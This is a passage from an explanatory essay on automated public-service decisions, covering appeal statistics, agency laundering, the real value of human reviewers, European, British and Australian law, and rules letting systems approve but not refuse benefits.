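The cases above suggest that appeal rates can be low even when decisions are wrong, though agencies like to cite low rates as a sign that their decisions are sound. In Michigan, people didn't know that anyone had accused them of fraud. In Australia, many couldn't find old payslips, so they paid. In South Africa, appeals go through the same online platform as applications, and campaigners say that roughly 14% of eligible people have no internet access (SABC News, *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026). Illness, shame and the prospect of a long wait also keep people from appealing, and these are common among those who most need a service.

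The share of appeals that succeed is no better as a measure of errors. Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, u the share of wrongly refused clients who appeal and v the share of rightly refused clients who appeal. If the tribunal always decides correctly, then

share of appeals that succeed = wu ÷ (wu + (1 − w)v).

This equals w only if both groups appeal at the same rate. In the invented comparison below, they do at agency B but not at agency A.

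| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 (10%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Wrongly refused clients who appeal | 300 | 100 |
| Rightly refused clients who appeal | 90 | 100 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 77% | 50% |

Agency B has fewer appeals and loses a smaller share of them, but it makes five times as many wrongful refusals. Somebody who saw only the appeals at agency A would know that 300 refusals were wrong and 90 were right. The other 9,610 refusals could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 99%.

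Critics of automation make the same mistake as agencies, in the other direction, when they treat the share of appeals that succeed as the error rate for all refusals. In 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long people need nursing care after leaving hospital. Their lawyers alleged that the program had an error rate of about 90%, because patients won nine in ten appeals, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are correct, patients appealed 200 of every 100,000 refusals and 180 of those were overturned. The appeals don't establish how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate is probably below 90%, though it could still be very high.

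A tribunal's limits can also distort the figures. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners in South Africa told the court that SASSA's system rejects 99% of appeals. They called this a red flag, together with a claimed 33% error rate in the databases. When an appeal can't consider new evidence, it will usually repeat the first answer, whether or not that answer was correct, so a 99% rejection rate isn't proof that nearly all the refusals were right.

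An agency that wants to know its error rate has to review refusals that nobody appealed. It could draw 400 at random, contact the clients, collect any missing evidence and decide each case afresh. If nearly all the clients took part, this would estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. Appeals are still useful for finding kinds of error. One successful appeal over a R700 gift from a sister is enough to show that the bank check treats gifts as wages, and the agency could then search for every other refusal that depended on one deposit.

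### Agency laundering

After such a refusal, it can be hard to find anyone who admits to making it. The assessor may say they followed the software, the vendor that it followed the contract, and the minister that they only approved a general policy. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes one way this happens. An organisation *launders its agency* when it has power over some matter, gives part of that power to a system, presents the system as neutral, relevant or reliable, and thereby obscures its own responsibility for the results. The term comes from an analogy with money laundering, which hides where money came from.

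An organisation obscures its responsibility for a decision when it lets people believe that the result came from the facts alone. Using a system to decide doesn't do this by itself. A shelter that draws lots for its last bed, and tells applicants that it chose to do so, has given up control over who gets the bed but hasn't hidden anything.

The South African grant clearly meets the first two conditions, because the government made the regulations and let the bank check decide whether a person was poor enough. The grant also meets the third. The Treasury told the High Court that no other method could prove people's income and support as reliably, but Twala noted that SASSA had called the check a blunt instrument in its own reports.

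It is harder to judge whether the government obscured its responsibility. Twala found that the government kept using the check to reduce the number of people it had to pay. If he is right, a client whom the system refused for having income was refused partly because the national budget had too little money, and she couldn't have known this from the decision. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but according to the judgment it budgeted for only 10.5 million. It could defend a refusal more easily by citing a client's bank account than by citing this shortfall.

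The government can answer that it hid very little from the public. It published the income limit and the spending cap, and its lawyers argued openly that the country couldn't afford a larger grant. It also denies the motive. It says the checks exist to stop fraud and payments to people who don't qualify, and the appeal court may agree. The charge of laundering therefore applies more to what the government told individual clients than to what it told the country.

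A more honest refusal could tell the woman in a few sentences that a deposit of R700 on 3 May put her above the limit, that the minister's regulations count every deposit as income, and that she has 90 days to show that the money was for her mother's medicine. If she was really refused because the budget has run out, the letter should say so and name the minister who set the budget, since no bank statement from her would change the outcome.

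## What human reviewers add, and when their review is real

South Africa's system can refuse a grant over a R700 deposit without an official looking at the bank statement. Many other agencies have a person review the model's assessment, and they cite that review when anyone objects to automated refusals. A reviewer can catch mistakes and answer to the client for the result. An official who presses "confirm" every thirty seconds does neither, but in the agency's records her work may look the same as that of a nurse who calls the pharmacist to check.

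### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can reliably improve on a model only if she has information the model didn't. If she sees just the entries that produced the score, she has to combine them better than the model did, which people seldom manage. The nurse who visited Mrs Pardoe saw the burnt pans and the untouched pills. An official checking the same result at head office has only the form, unless he telephones someone or the client has already had a chance to reply.

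Finding and weighing that information takes time. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals in two months, after a computer found a mismatch between the diagnosis and the test or treatment. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment and that patients had already received the treatment.

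The reviewer also has to understand both the service and the model's weaknesses. A nurse can tell whether heart failure explains why a client no longer cooks. But she may not think to check the client's answer about showering if she doesn't know that the model relies on what clients say about it.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reverse the result without suffering for it. Staff using UnitedHealth's nH Predict program, which estimates how long patients need nursing care, were formally free to disagree with it. But the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the program's estimate, and that employees who strayed from it risked discipline. The company said the program was only a guide and did not decide coverage. In Poland, a computer sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks could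 change the category. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100, for reasons that included lack of time and fear of supervisors.

A low override rate is a warning sign, but a high one doesn't prove that reviewers are helping. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. One reviewer reverses 64 of the wrongful refusals and 36 of the correct ones. Another reverses 100 refusals at random, about 10 of them wrongful. Both have an override rate of 10%. If a wrongful refusal does nine times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the first reviewer prevents 576 units of harm and causes 36, while the second prevents about 90 and causes about 90.

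An agency could check whether its reviewers are really examining the model's assessments by adding old files with known mistakes to their queue and counting how many of the mistakes they catch. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the scans of real luggage. The agency could also see how the catch rate changes when the queue gets longer or a manager starts to question overrides.

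### What European and British law count as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

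Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities finished in 2018, a refusal can still be "solely" automated when somebody signs it, so a company can't avoid the article that way. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023 to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't persuaded that their part had been more than symbolic.

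The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a different way to avoid the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a woman known as OQ, and the bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

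The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision. Under the ruling, whether scoring counts as an automated decision depends on how lenders use the score, whatever their contracts say about who decides.

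It is unclear how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, the score has surely determined the outcome in most of those cases. If it refuses 70 and approves the other 30 after reading their payslips, the answer is less clear. A high rate of agreement could also mean only that the score is good, so a court would have to look at what information the bank's staff had and whether they used it.

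British law has moved away from a general ban. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaces Article 22 with four new articles. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine if they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, and would cover a care assessment like Mrs Pardoe's. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation.

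The British data regulator's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, written under the earlier law, gives more detail on what real review requires. It says reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendations. They must have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against the system, and they should weigh its recommendation against all the available input data and any additional factors. The guidance covers information, competence and authority fairly well, and also warns organisations about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence should have led to a different decision.

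Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include deciding on public benefits, scoring most borrowers, and pricing life and health insurance. An amending law has postponed these duties for such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission has separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

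The Act probably won't cover the simplest points tables, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only follow rules written by people. Article 22 does cover them, since it applies to any automated processing of personal data. But neither law sets a minimum time for reviewing a case or requires an agency to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

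Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid or restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require officials to keep the final say, and others call for meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can spot and correct a model's mistakes, and that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption.

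If he is right, the policies fail to protect clients and also let agencies use models that nobody would accept without a reviewer, because the reviewer appears to make up for the models' defects. For example, a legislature may let an unreliable program "assist" an overworked official with decisions about food aid, even though it would never let the program refuse aid by itself. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had little chance of noticing the problem. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

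Green proposes *institutional* oversight, which starts before an agency adopts a model. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the model only if the public approved. For Mrs Pardoe's funding model, the agency would have to test whether nurses who see a result of level 3 can tell when level 5 is right, and publish what it found.

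The proposal puts the burden on the organisation that can best afford the research. But a public body may approve a poor system because none of its members understands the evidence, and a long approval process could keep a bad manual procedure in place. Green can reply that a few months' delay is acceptable for a system that will decide thousands of cases. His claim about reviewers is harder to assess because some experiments support it much better than others.

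### Experiments on reviewers

Green's own experiments are among the most discouraging. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), he and Yiling Chen recruited more than 500 people online and asked each to predict how likely 25 real American defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. They paid more for accurate predictions. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant, and some also saw a model's estimate. People who saw the estimate predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the model alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate they or the model had been. The estimates also pushed people toward higher predictions about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for White ones.

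A reviewer can thus add bias to a model's output, even if the model treats the two groups alike. In a later study of simulated bail and loan decisions, Green and Chen found that showing people a risk score also made them pay more attention to risk relative to other considerations. If that holds for loan officers, seeing the score could lead them to refuse someone they would otherwise have approved, and a more accurate score wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

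In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Dutch participants saw a prediction about the performance of each of three teachers, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and chose which teacher should lose their contract. In studies with 605 and 904 people, and in a third with 1,345 civil servants, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

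The second study also found *selective adherence*, meaning that people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they had become more careful after a recent scandal, in which Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. This is plausible, but the study can't show how long such caution lasts.

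The experiments compared the same advice from two sources, so they provide little evidence of how often reviewers catch mistakes. An official who trusts an algorithm only as much as a colleague may still follow wrong advice from either.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners who answer a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, and a model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a software fault made the model calculate some inputs wrongly, so the screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, uses this fault to study how the screeners responded to wrong scores. It compares their decisions with the scores the model should have shown. The screeners changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, but they were less likely to follow a score when it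 was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, for which a screener needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2025) examined an American court system where judges setting bail received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it using the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and most of the overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking recent events.

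*Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, is the most hopeful of these studies and the only one to randomize access to a real tool and follow what happened to the people concerned. Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether American child-protection workers could see a model's risk score when deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate. They report that access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by about 30%. The workers did not simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that, because the score summarized a family's history, they could focus more on the details of the new allegation.

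### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the reviewers knew. Green and Chen's participants had little beyond a short profile and no experience of bail, so they could add little. The Allegheny screeners had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, which the model didn't use, and they could look up the family's records themselves. A wrong score could look odd beside what they had just read.

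Whether reviewers catch a mistake also depends on what kind it is. If a software fault gives a low score to a family with a long and alarming history, an experienced screener can notice the contradiction. Most errors are harder to notice. When a defendant rated as a 20% risk fails to appear, the model hasn't malfunctioned, and the judge may have had no sign that he would. Allegheny is therefore good evidence that people catch faults, but weaker evidence that they improve a model that is working as intended.

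Judges see the defendant and hear the lawyers, but most used this extra information badly. This suggests that information helps only if reviewers can tell how much weight to give it, which is hard to learn without feedback. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether he would have come back to court, whereas a nurse who visits Mrs Pardoe again next month can see how she is managing.

The studies also make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compare judges' overrides with the algorithm alone, while Grimon and Mills compare workers who have a score with workers who don't. Both findings could hold in the same office. Suppose, to take invented figures, that workers alone make 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, workers with a score make 160 and the model alone makes 140. Workers then make 40 fewer mistakes with the score than without it, but still 20 more than the model alone. An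 agency that isn't allowed to automate the decision needs to compare workers with and without the score. An agency deciding whether to have a reviewer at all needs to compare workers who have the score with the model alone.

An agency that wants to copy the best 10% of judges by letting only its better reviewers override would first have to identify those reviewers. If an official makes 50 overrides and 30 turn out to be right, her true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so she may be no better than chance. Pooling the overrides of many officials gives more information, and may show which reasons for overriding tend to be right. If "client understates her difficulties" proves right in 80% of cases, an agency can accept that reason even from a new nurse.

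### Limiting overrides

Most agencies limit overrides, through a shortage of places, a supervisor's limited patience or paperwork. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides. In each of T periods, a default rule gives one place to the needier of two households. The caseworker sees how much more good the place would do for the other household. She has K overrides in total and must decide each period whether to use one or save it.

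A reviewer with a limited number of overrides should use one when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it for later. With two periods left and one override, that value is the average gain she can expect in the last period. Suppose the default is best half the time and an override gains 10 points the other half. Saving the override is then worth 5 points on average, so she should use it the first time it would gain 10.

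Suppose that when the default isn't best, the gain from overriding it is 2 points in nine cases out of ten and 82 in the tenth. The average gain is still 10, so the threshold is still 5, but now she should skip the gains of 2 and save the override for a gain of 82. Her chance of using it in the first period falls from 50% to 5%. Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often she overrides depends only on the shape of the distribution of gains. If every gain were a thousand times as large, the threshold would rise by the same factor and she would override equally often.

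The number of overrides is fixed in the model, but an agency can use the same calculation to choose it. In the example with equal gains, the first override adds 7.5 points and the second adds 2.5. With rare large gains, the first adds 8.85 and the second only 1.15. If each override uses supervisors' time worth 2 points, the agency should allow two overrides in the example with equal gains and one in the example with rare large gains.

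Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. They inferred the usual rule from past assignments and counted departures from it as overrides. Overrides were more common when people had recently left scarce housing, as the model implies. They also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. Caseworkers may have been spending a budget early, but staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern.

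The model assumes that a caseworker knows the gain from an override and never makes things worse by mistake, which was plainly untrue of most of the bail judges. A quota on overrides also suits scarce housing better than it suits an entitlement. If Mrs Pardoe qualifies for level 5, her nurse can't reasonably tell her that the year's overrides have run out.

Paperwork can limit overrides even when no one sets a numerical limit. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. Avola encodes the written law as a set of rules, and legal experts check the translation. In its public register of algorithms, the city classes Avola as high-risk and explains that caseworkers have discretion over the final decision.

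Whether they really have it depends on how much extra work it takes to disagree. If a caseworker has to justify each departure from Avola's advice but can accept the advice with one click, she will save perhaps fifteen minutes by agreeing. On a busy day, that could be enough to make her agree in a doubtful case. Reasons for overrides are still worth collecting, because an agency can't learn from the overrides without them. It could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the caseworker agreed, or whenever she refuses someone.

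A public register is unlikely to reveal such pressures. De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil-society groups to map how the wider system around the software worked. The group identified hazards that the register alone did not show, including wrongful denial of benefits and clients' inability to contest a wrong decision. A study of eight people can't establish how often either happens, but it shows why an official description of a caseworker's role is poor evidence that her review is real.

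### How Australia's aged-care tool sets funding

Under Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, a trained person meets every client and may have the information the algorithm lacks, but can't use it to change the result.

The questions in the interview come from 11 assessment instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The answers place a person at one of eight funding levels, which range from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. A mistake of one level changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

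Researchers have validated each of the 11 instruments, but each still makes errors, and these can accumulate and make the total wrong. If each instrument were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of clients. Fewer than the remaining 43% would get the wrong funding level, because many of the mistakes wouldn't change the level and some would cancel out.

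Translating answers into money is a separate problem. The best method would be to record what care people with different needs receive and which amounts lead to good outcomes. The Hindustan Times article explains that experts instead used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. The article found no public evidence that anyone had tested those estimates against real services, and it warns that the algorithm may give systematically less than experts would.

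Legally, a person still makes the decision. According to internal emails released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), *assessment delegates* approve access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decide the funding level under section 78. But they must decide the level by the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, so they sign a result they have no power to change. The Australian system would have human involvement in every case if that meant only that an official formally takes the decision. But it would fail the European guidelines, which require authority to change the outcome.

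### The argument for consistency

The government had a serious reason for removing the override, which was to give clients with the same needs the same funding wherever they live. If one nurse raises the level of 30 in every 100 clients and her colleague raises the level of only 2, two equally frail people could get budgets A$10,000 apart because of who visited them. Clients who argue well, or whose children do, would probably gain most. The department also points out that funding is limited, so a generous nurse may be spending money that somebody else needs.

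The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, has defended the reforms by saying that the previous system misallocated A$4 billion, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. If he is right, the human judgements in the old system may have been poor, and restoring them would not clearly be an improvement. But the figure doesn't show that the new tool allocates the money better. Consistent results wouldn't show that either, because an algorithm that gave everyone the same level of care would also be consistent.

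Fixed rules also make only part of the process consistent. Two assessors can still record different answers for the same person, and an assessor who knows the rules may be tempted to slant the entries. Mrs Pardoe's nurse could write that she can't shower alone and get her level 5. That entry would look false but be true, but another nurse might do the same just because she liked the client. An open override with a written reason would at least let auditors see the disagreement and check whether some assessors use overrides too freely.

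Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant who helped design the tool, called the final system a fundamental betrayal of what the design group had intended (HelloCare, 2026).

### Reviews and complaints

By late March 2026, about 800 people had formally asked for a review of their assessment. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that review requests later rose nearly sixfold. Requests for information and support from the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps clients with complaints, rose by 50% over three months. The media also reported that some people got less funding after a new assessment even though their needs had grown.

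These figures show growing dissatisfaction, but not how many levels were wrong or how many reviews changed them. Clients often don't know how their answers led to the result, which makes it hard to say what a reviewer should correct. The rules probably limit the reviewer too. He can correct a false entry and run the calculation again, but if the table gives too little weight to a failing memory, he still has to apply it, just as the original assessor did.

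The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent watchdog, argued in its *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) that faults in the home-support programme, including flaws in the tool, long waits and client charges, were all too often speeding up people's decline. In April, Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners had welcomed the Ombudsman's decision to investigate. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

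### The Ombudsman's findings

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This contradicts the main argument for removing the override. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* also reports his view that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own rules and might still misunderstand them. If the department didn't know what powers its assessors had, the assessors probably didn't either.

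The ombudsman found weaknesses in competence as well as authority. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their contracts required, or made assessment companies meet their quality-control duties. This complicates the case for an override. The law would have to limit the power to people with confirmed qualifications, or careless decisions could replace the algorithm's consistent mistakes.

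The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, EconoTimes reports. One was to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and give people a way to seek review. The other was to have a body that monitors and audits such decisions. Social Mag adds that the department did not use complaints enough to find faults in the system.

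Press accounts differ on how far the report criticises the results themselves. Orange City Life says many of the outcomes were inappropriate. But the investigation did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so the complaints it examined can show that inappropriate results occur, but not what share of clients they affect. Anderson asked for an independent clinical evaluation, which could measure that share if experts who don't know the tool's results reassessed a random sample of clients.

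### The government's response

The department only "noted" the recommendation to let assessors substitute their own decision. It pointed instead to an escalation process that lets assessors refer complex cases to the department. Anderson doubted this would be enough. On 16 October, only ten days before his report came out, the government had announced the review route due in January 2027.

Escalation keeps assessors from using an override too freely, and a small central team could apply the same standard across the country. But the official who can act on the case hasn't seen the client's home, and the assessor who has must persuade that official in writing while the client waits. The process could still work well if the department accepted assessors' observations as evidence, answered within days and published how often it changed the result.

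The health and aged-care ministers said they had heard that the system "isn't always getting it right" and would consider the report carefully. They have also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities. The review is due in the first half of 2027, when assessors will have worked without an override for more than a year.

An opposition bill to restore human override of the Support at Home algorithms passed the Senate in 2026, but the government moved to shut down debate on it, according to Aged Care Insite. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* describes this as one of 19 recommendations and reports that senators thought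 the tools often underestimated people's needs.

An override would correct some of those estimates, but it wouldn't create more places. At the end of June, more than 106,000 people were still waiting for the level of help already approved for them. If assessors could raise funding levels and the budget stayed the same, some of those people might wait longer. Parliament would therefore have to decide whether to fund the corrections as well as allow them.

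## Letting a system approve but not refuse

An override would let Australia's aged-care assessors correct the algorithm after it has set a funding level. Another approach limits what the system can decide. The system may grant a service without review, but only a person may refuse, reduce or withdraw one. Such a system has two possible results, "grant" and "refer to a person", so it can't act by itself on a calculation that a client probably doesn't qualify.

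The person who decides must be free to approve. Australia's assessment delegates sign off on funding levels they can't change, so their signatures wouldn't satisfy the rule.

The rule also has to cover the time a file waits for an official. If a woman's benefit ends on Friday and an official reaches her renewal three weeks later, she goes three weeks without the benefit even though nobody has refused her. For people who already receive a service, the rule works only if the service continues until a person decides. New applicants have no such protection unless the agency starts the service provisionally.

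### A ban or near certainty

A weaker rule would let the system refuse clients who almost certainly don't qualify. With the losses assumed earlier, automatic refusal had the lowest expected loss once the probability of ineligibility passed about 0.967. A ban on automatic refusal sends those clients to a person as well.

When the model gives a client a probability of 0.98, automatic refusal has an expected cost of 0.18 and referral costs 0.30, so banning automatic refusal adds 0.12. The ban can never add more than 0.30, the cost of the review. But if the model is overconfident and the true probability is 0.92, refusal has an expected cost of 0.72 and the ban saves 0.42. The ban is therefore the better choice if there is more than about a 22% chance that the model is this overconfident, assuming the reviewer gets the answer right.

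A ban on automated refusals is also easier to enforce than a rule that allows them when the model is nearly certain. Under that rule, an agency has to keep checking that the model is right in 98 of 100 cases when it reports 98% certainty, and a manager who is short of money can lower the limit to 90% without anyone outside noticing. Under a ban, an auditor looks for refusals that no person decided, and checks whether the people named on the other refusals really decided them.

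### What existing versions forbid

Canada applies a version of the rule to temporary visitor visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the immigration department's official impact assessment of the system. The system sorts applications by complexity and can decide by itself that an applicant is eligible, but it cannot decide that one is ineligible, and officers make all the refusals. Officers also make the final decision on applicants the system has found eligible, because they still have to check whether each one is admissible to Canada, and they may reopen the question of eligibility if they find something relevant.

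The department rated the system's impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only positive decisions. That rating seems too generous. The assessment gives little detail about how the sorting affects the way an application is handled later, so outsiders can't tell how much longer a supposedly complex case waits.

California's SB 1120, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software "deny, delay, or modify" care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A doctor or another competent health professional has to decide after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The ban doesn't cover refusals on other grounds, such as a lapsed policy. The law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a professional. If a court read that literally, a professional would have to make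 approvals as well as refusals. The ban on delay, read literally, could also cover the time a request spends waiting for a doctor, so the deadlines for decisions matter. Insurers have five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones.

Scotland has the simplest version. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, the government automates benefit decisions only where the outcome favours the client. It does this for the Scottish Child Payment, among other benefits.

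*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a different rule for humanitarian aid. It describes a small model meant to rank households by how people from many cultures think scarce aid should be shared. The model "may build a queue for human review" but "may not reject anyone on its own". It doesn't approve anyone either, since a person judges the cases in the queue. Nowak has so far trained the model only on an invented population, so the tests show that it can recover preferences he planted there, but not whether it would rank real families well.

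A queue can exclude people without rejecting them. Suppose 10,000 households register for aid, the budget covers 2,000, and staff have time to read only the first 2,500 files. The other 7,500 get nothing, though no person has looked at their files. Nowak cites Novissi, a cash programme in Togo that ranked households using mobile-phone data. In a rural evaluation, the ranking missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach. A ban on automatic rejection would do little for such households unless staff also read some files from the bottom of the list.

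Automatic approval has a similar problem when places are limited, because each bed that a shelter's system fills without review is unavailable to somebody who comes later. Letting a system approve but not refuse therefore works much better for a benefit that everyone who qualifies can have than for a fixed number of beds.

### New Zealand's automatic suspensions

New Zealand's apparent approve-but-not-refuse rule was a plan for one benefit. The Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, first approved a standard for automated decisions in 2022. The version in New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023) did not forbid automated refusals, but it required the ministry to check that automated decisions did not deny clients their "full and correct entitlement", and to have a person review any decision a client challenged.

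The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) describes an automated system, already in use by February 2025, that asked people on health-related benefits for a new medical certificate and stopped their payments if they sent neither the certificate nor a good reason for the delay.

Two months later, Parliament was considering a bill to extend automation to renewals of Jobseeker Support, the main unemployment benefit. Critics feared that the bill would also allow automated sanctions. The ministry told RNZ that the system would not decline benefits and that a staff member would make any decision not to renew one (*Ministry of Social Development to use basic AI to regrant benefits*, 2025). It added that it had no plans to automate decisions about sanctions or about clients who failed to meet their obligations. These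 were statements of intent, and the standard did not make them binding.

In late May 2026, New Zealand's Parliament passed a broader law under urgency, a procedure for passing bills quickly. As introduced, the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* repealed the list that limited which subjects automation could cover. It let the ministry approve automated systems for decisions across the benefit system if it had a standard covering topics such as accuracy, bias and human oversight. The bill did not require a person to make the decision when a benefit was refused.

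The ministry soon used the new power. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), dated 1 July, covers two benefits for people who raise children whose parents can't. The system may continue the payments if the carer confirms nothing has changed, and suspend them if the carer doesn't reply in time. From 30 November, a similar procedure applies to clients who have to renew their medical evidence. The ministry must normally give them 20 working days' notice, suspend the benefit if the evidence doesn't arrive, and cancel it if the evidence still hasn't arrived after another eight weeks. Many of the client's other payments stop at the same time. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026) explains that when a child turns 18, the system will remove the child from the caregiver's payments unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still dependent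 and in education.

For some clients, New Zealand has reversed the approve-but-not-refuse rule. According to the Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement for the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), staff must check certain cases before a payment continues, such as those of clients who have declared no change in their circumstances for three years. No one has to check before the system suspends a client who hasn't answered. Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* (2026) adds that the ministry was withdrawing automation from some food and dental grants to strengthen human involvement, but could still use automation to stop a benefit in some circumstances.

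The government argues that automation reduces delays and errors and gives staff more time to help people find work. The minister, Louise Upston, said in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* that the law doesn't change who is eligible. The ministry's best example is a winter heating payment to more than 900,000 people, which it estimates would take about 600 staff eight weeks to grant by hand. This strongly supports automatic grants, which the approve-but-not-refuse rule allows, but it doesn't support automatic suspensions. A stronger argument for suspensions is that regular reviews catch changes before clients build up large debts.

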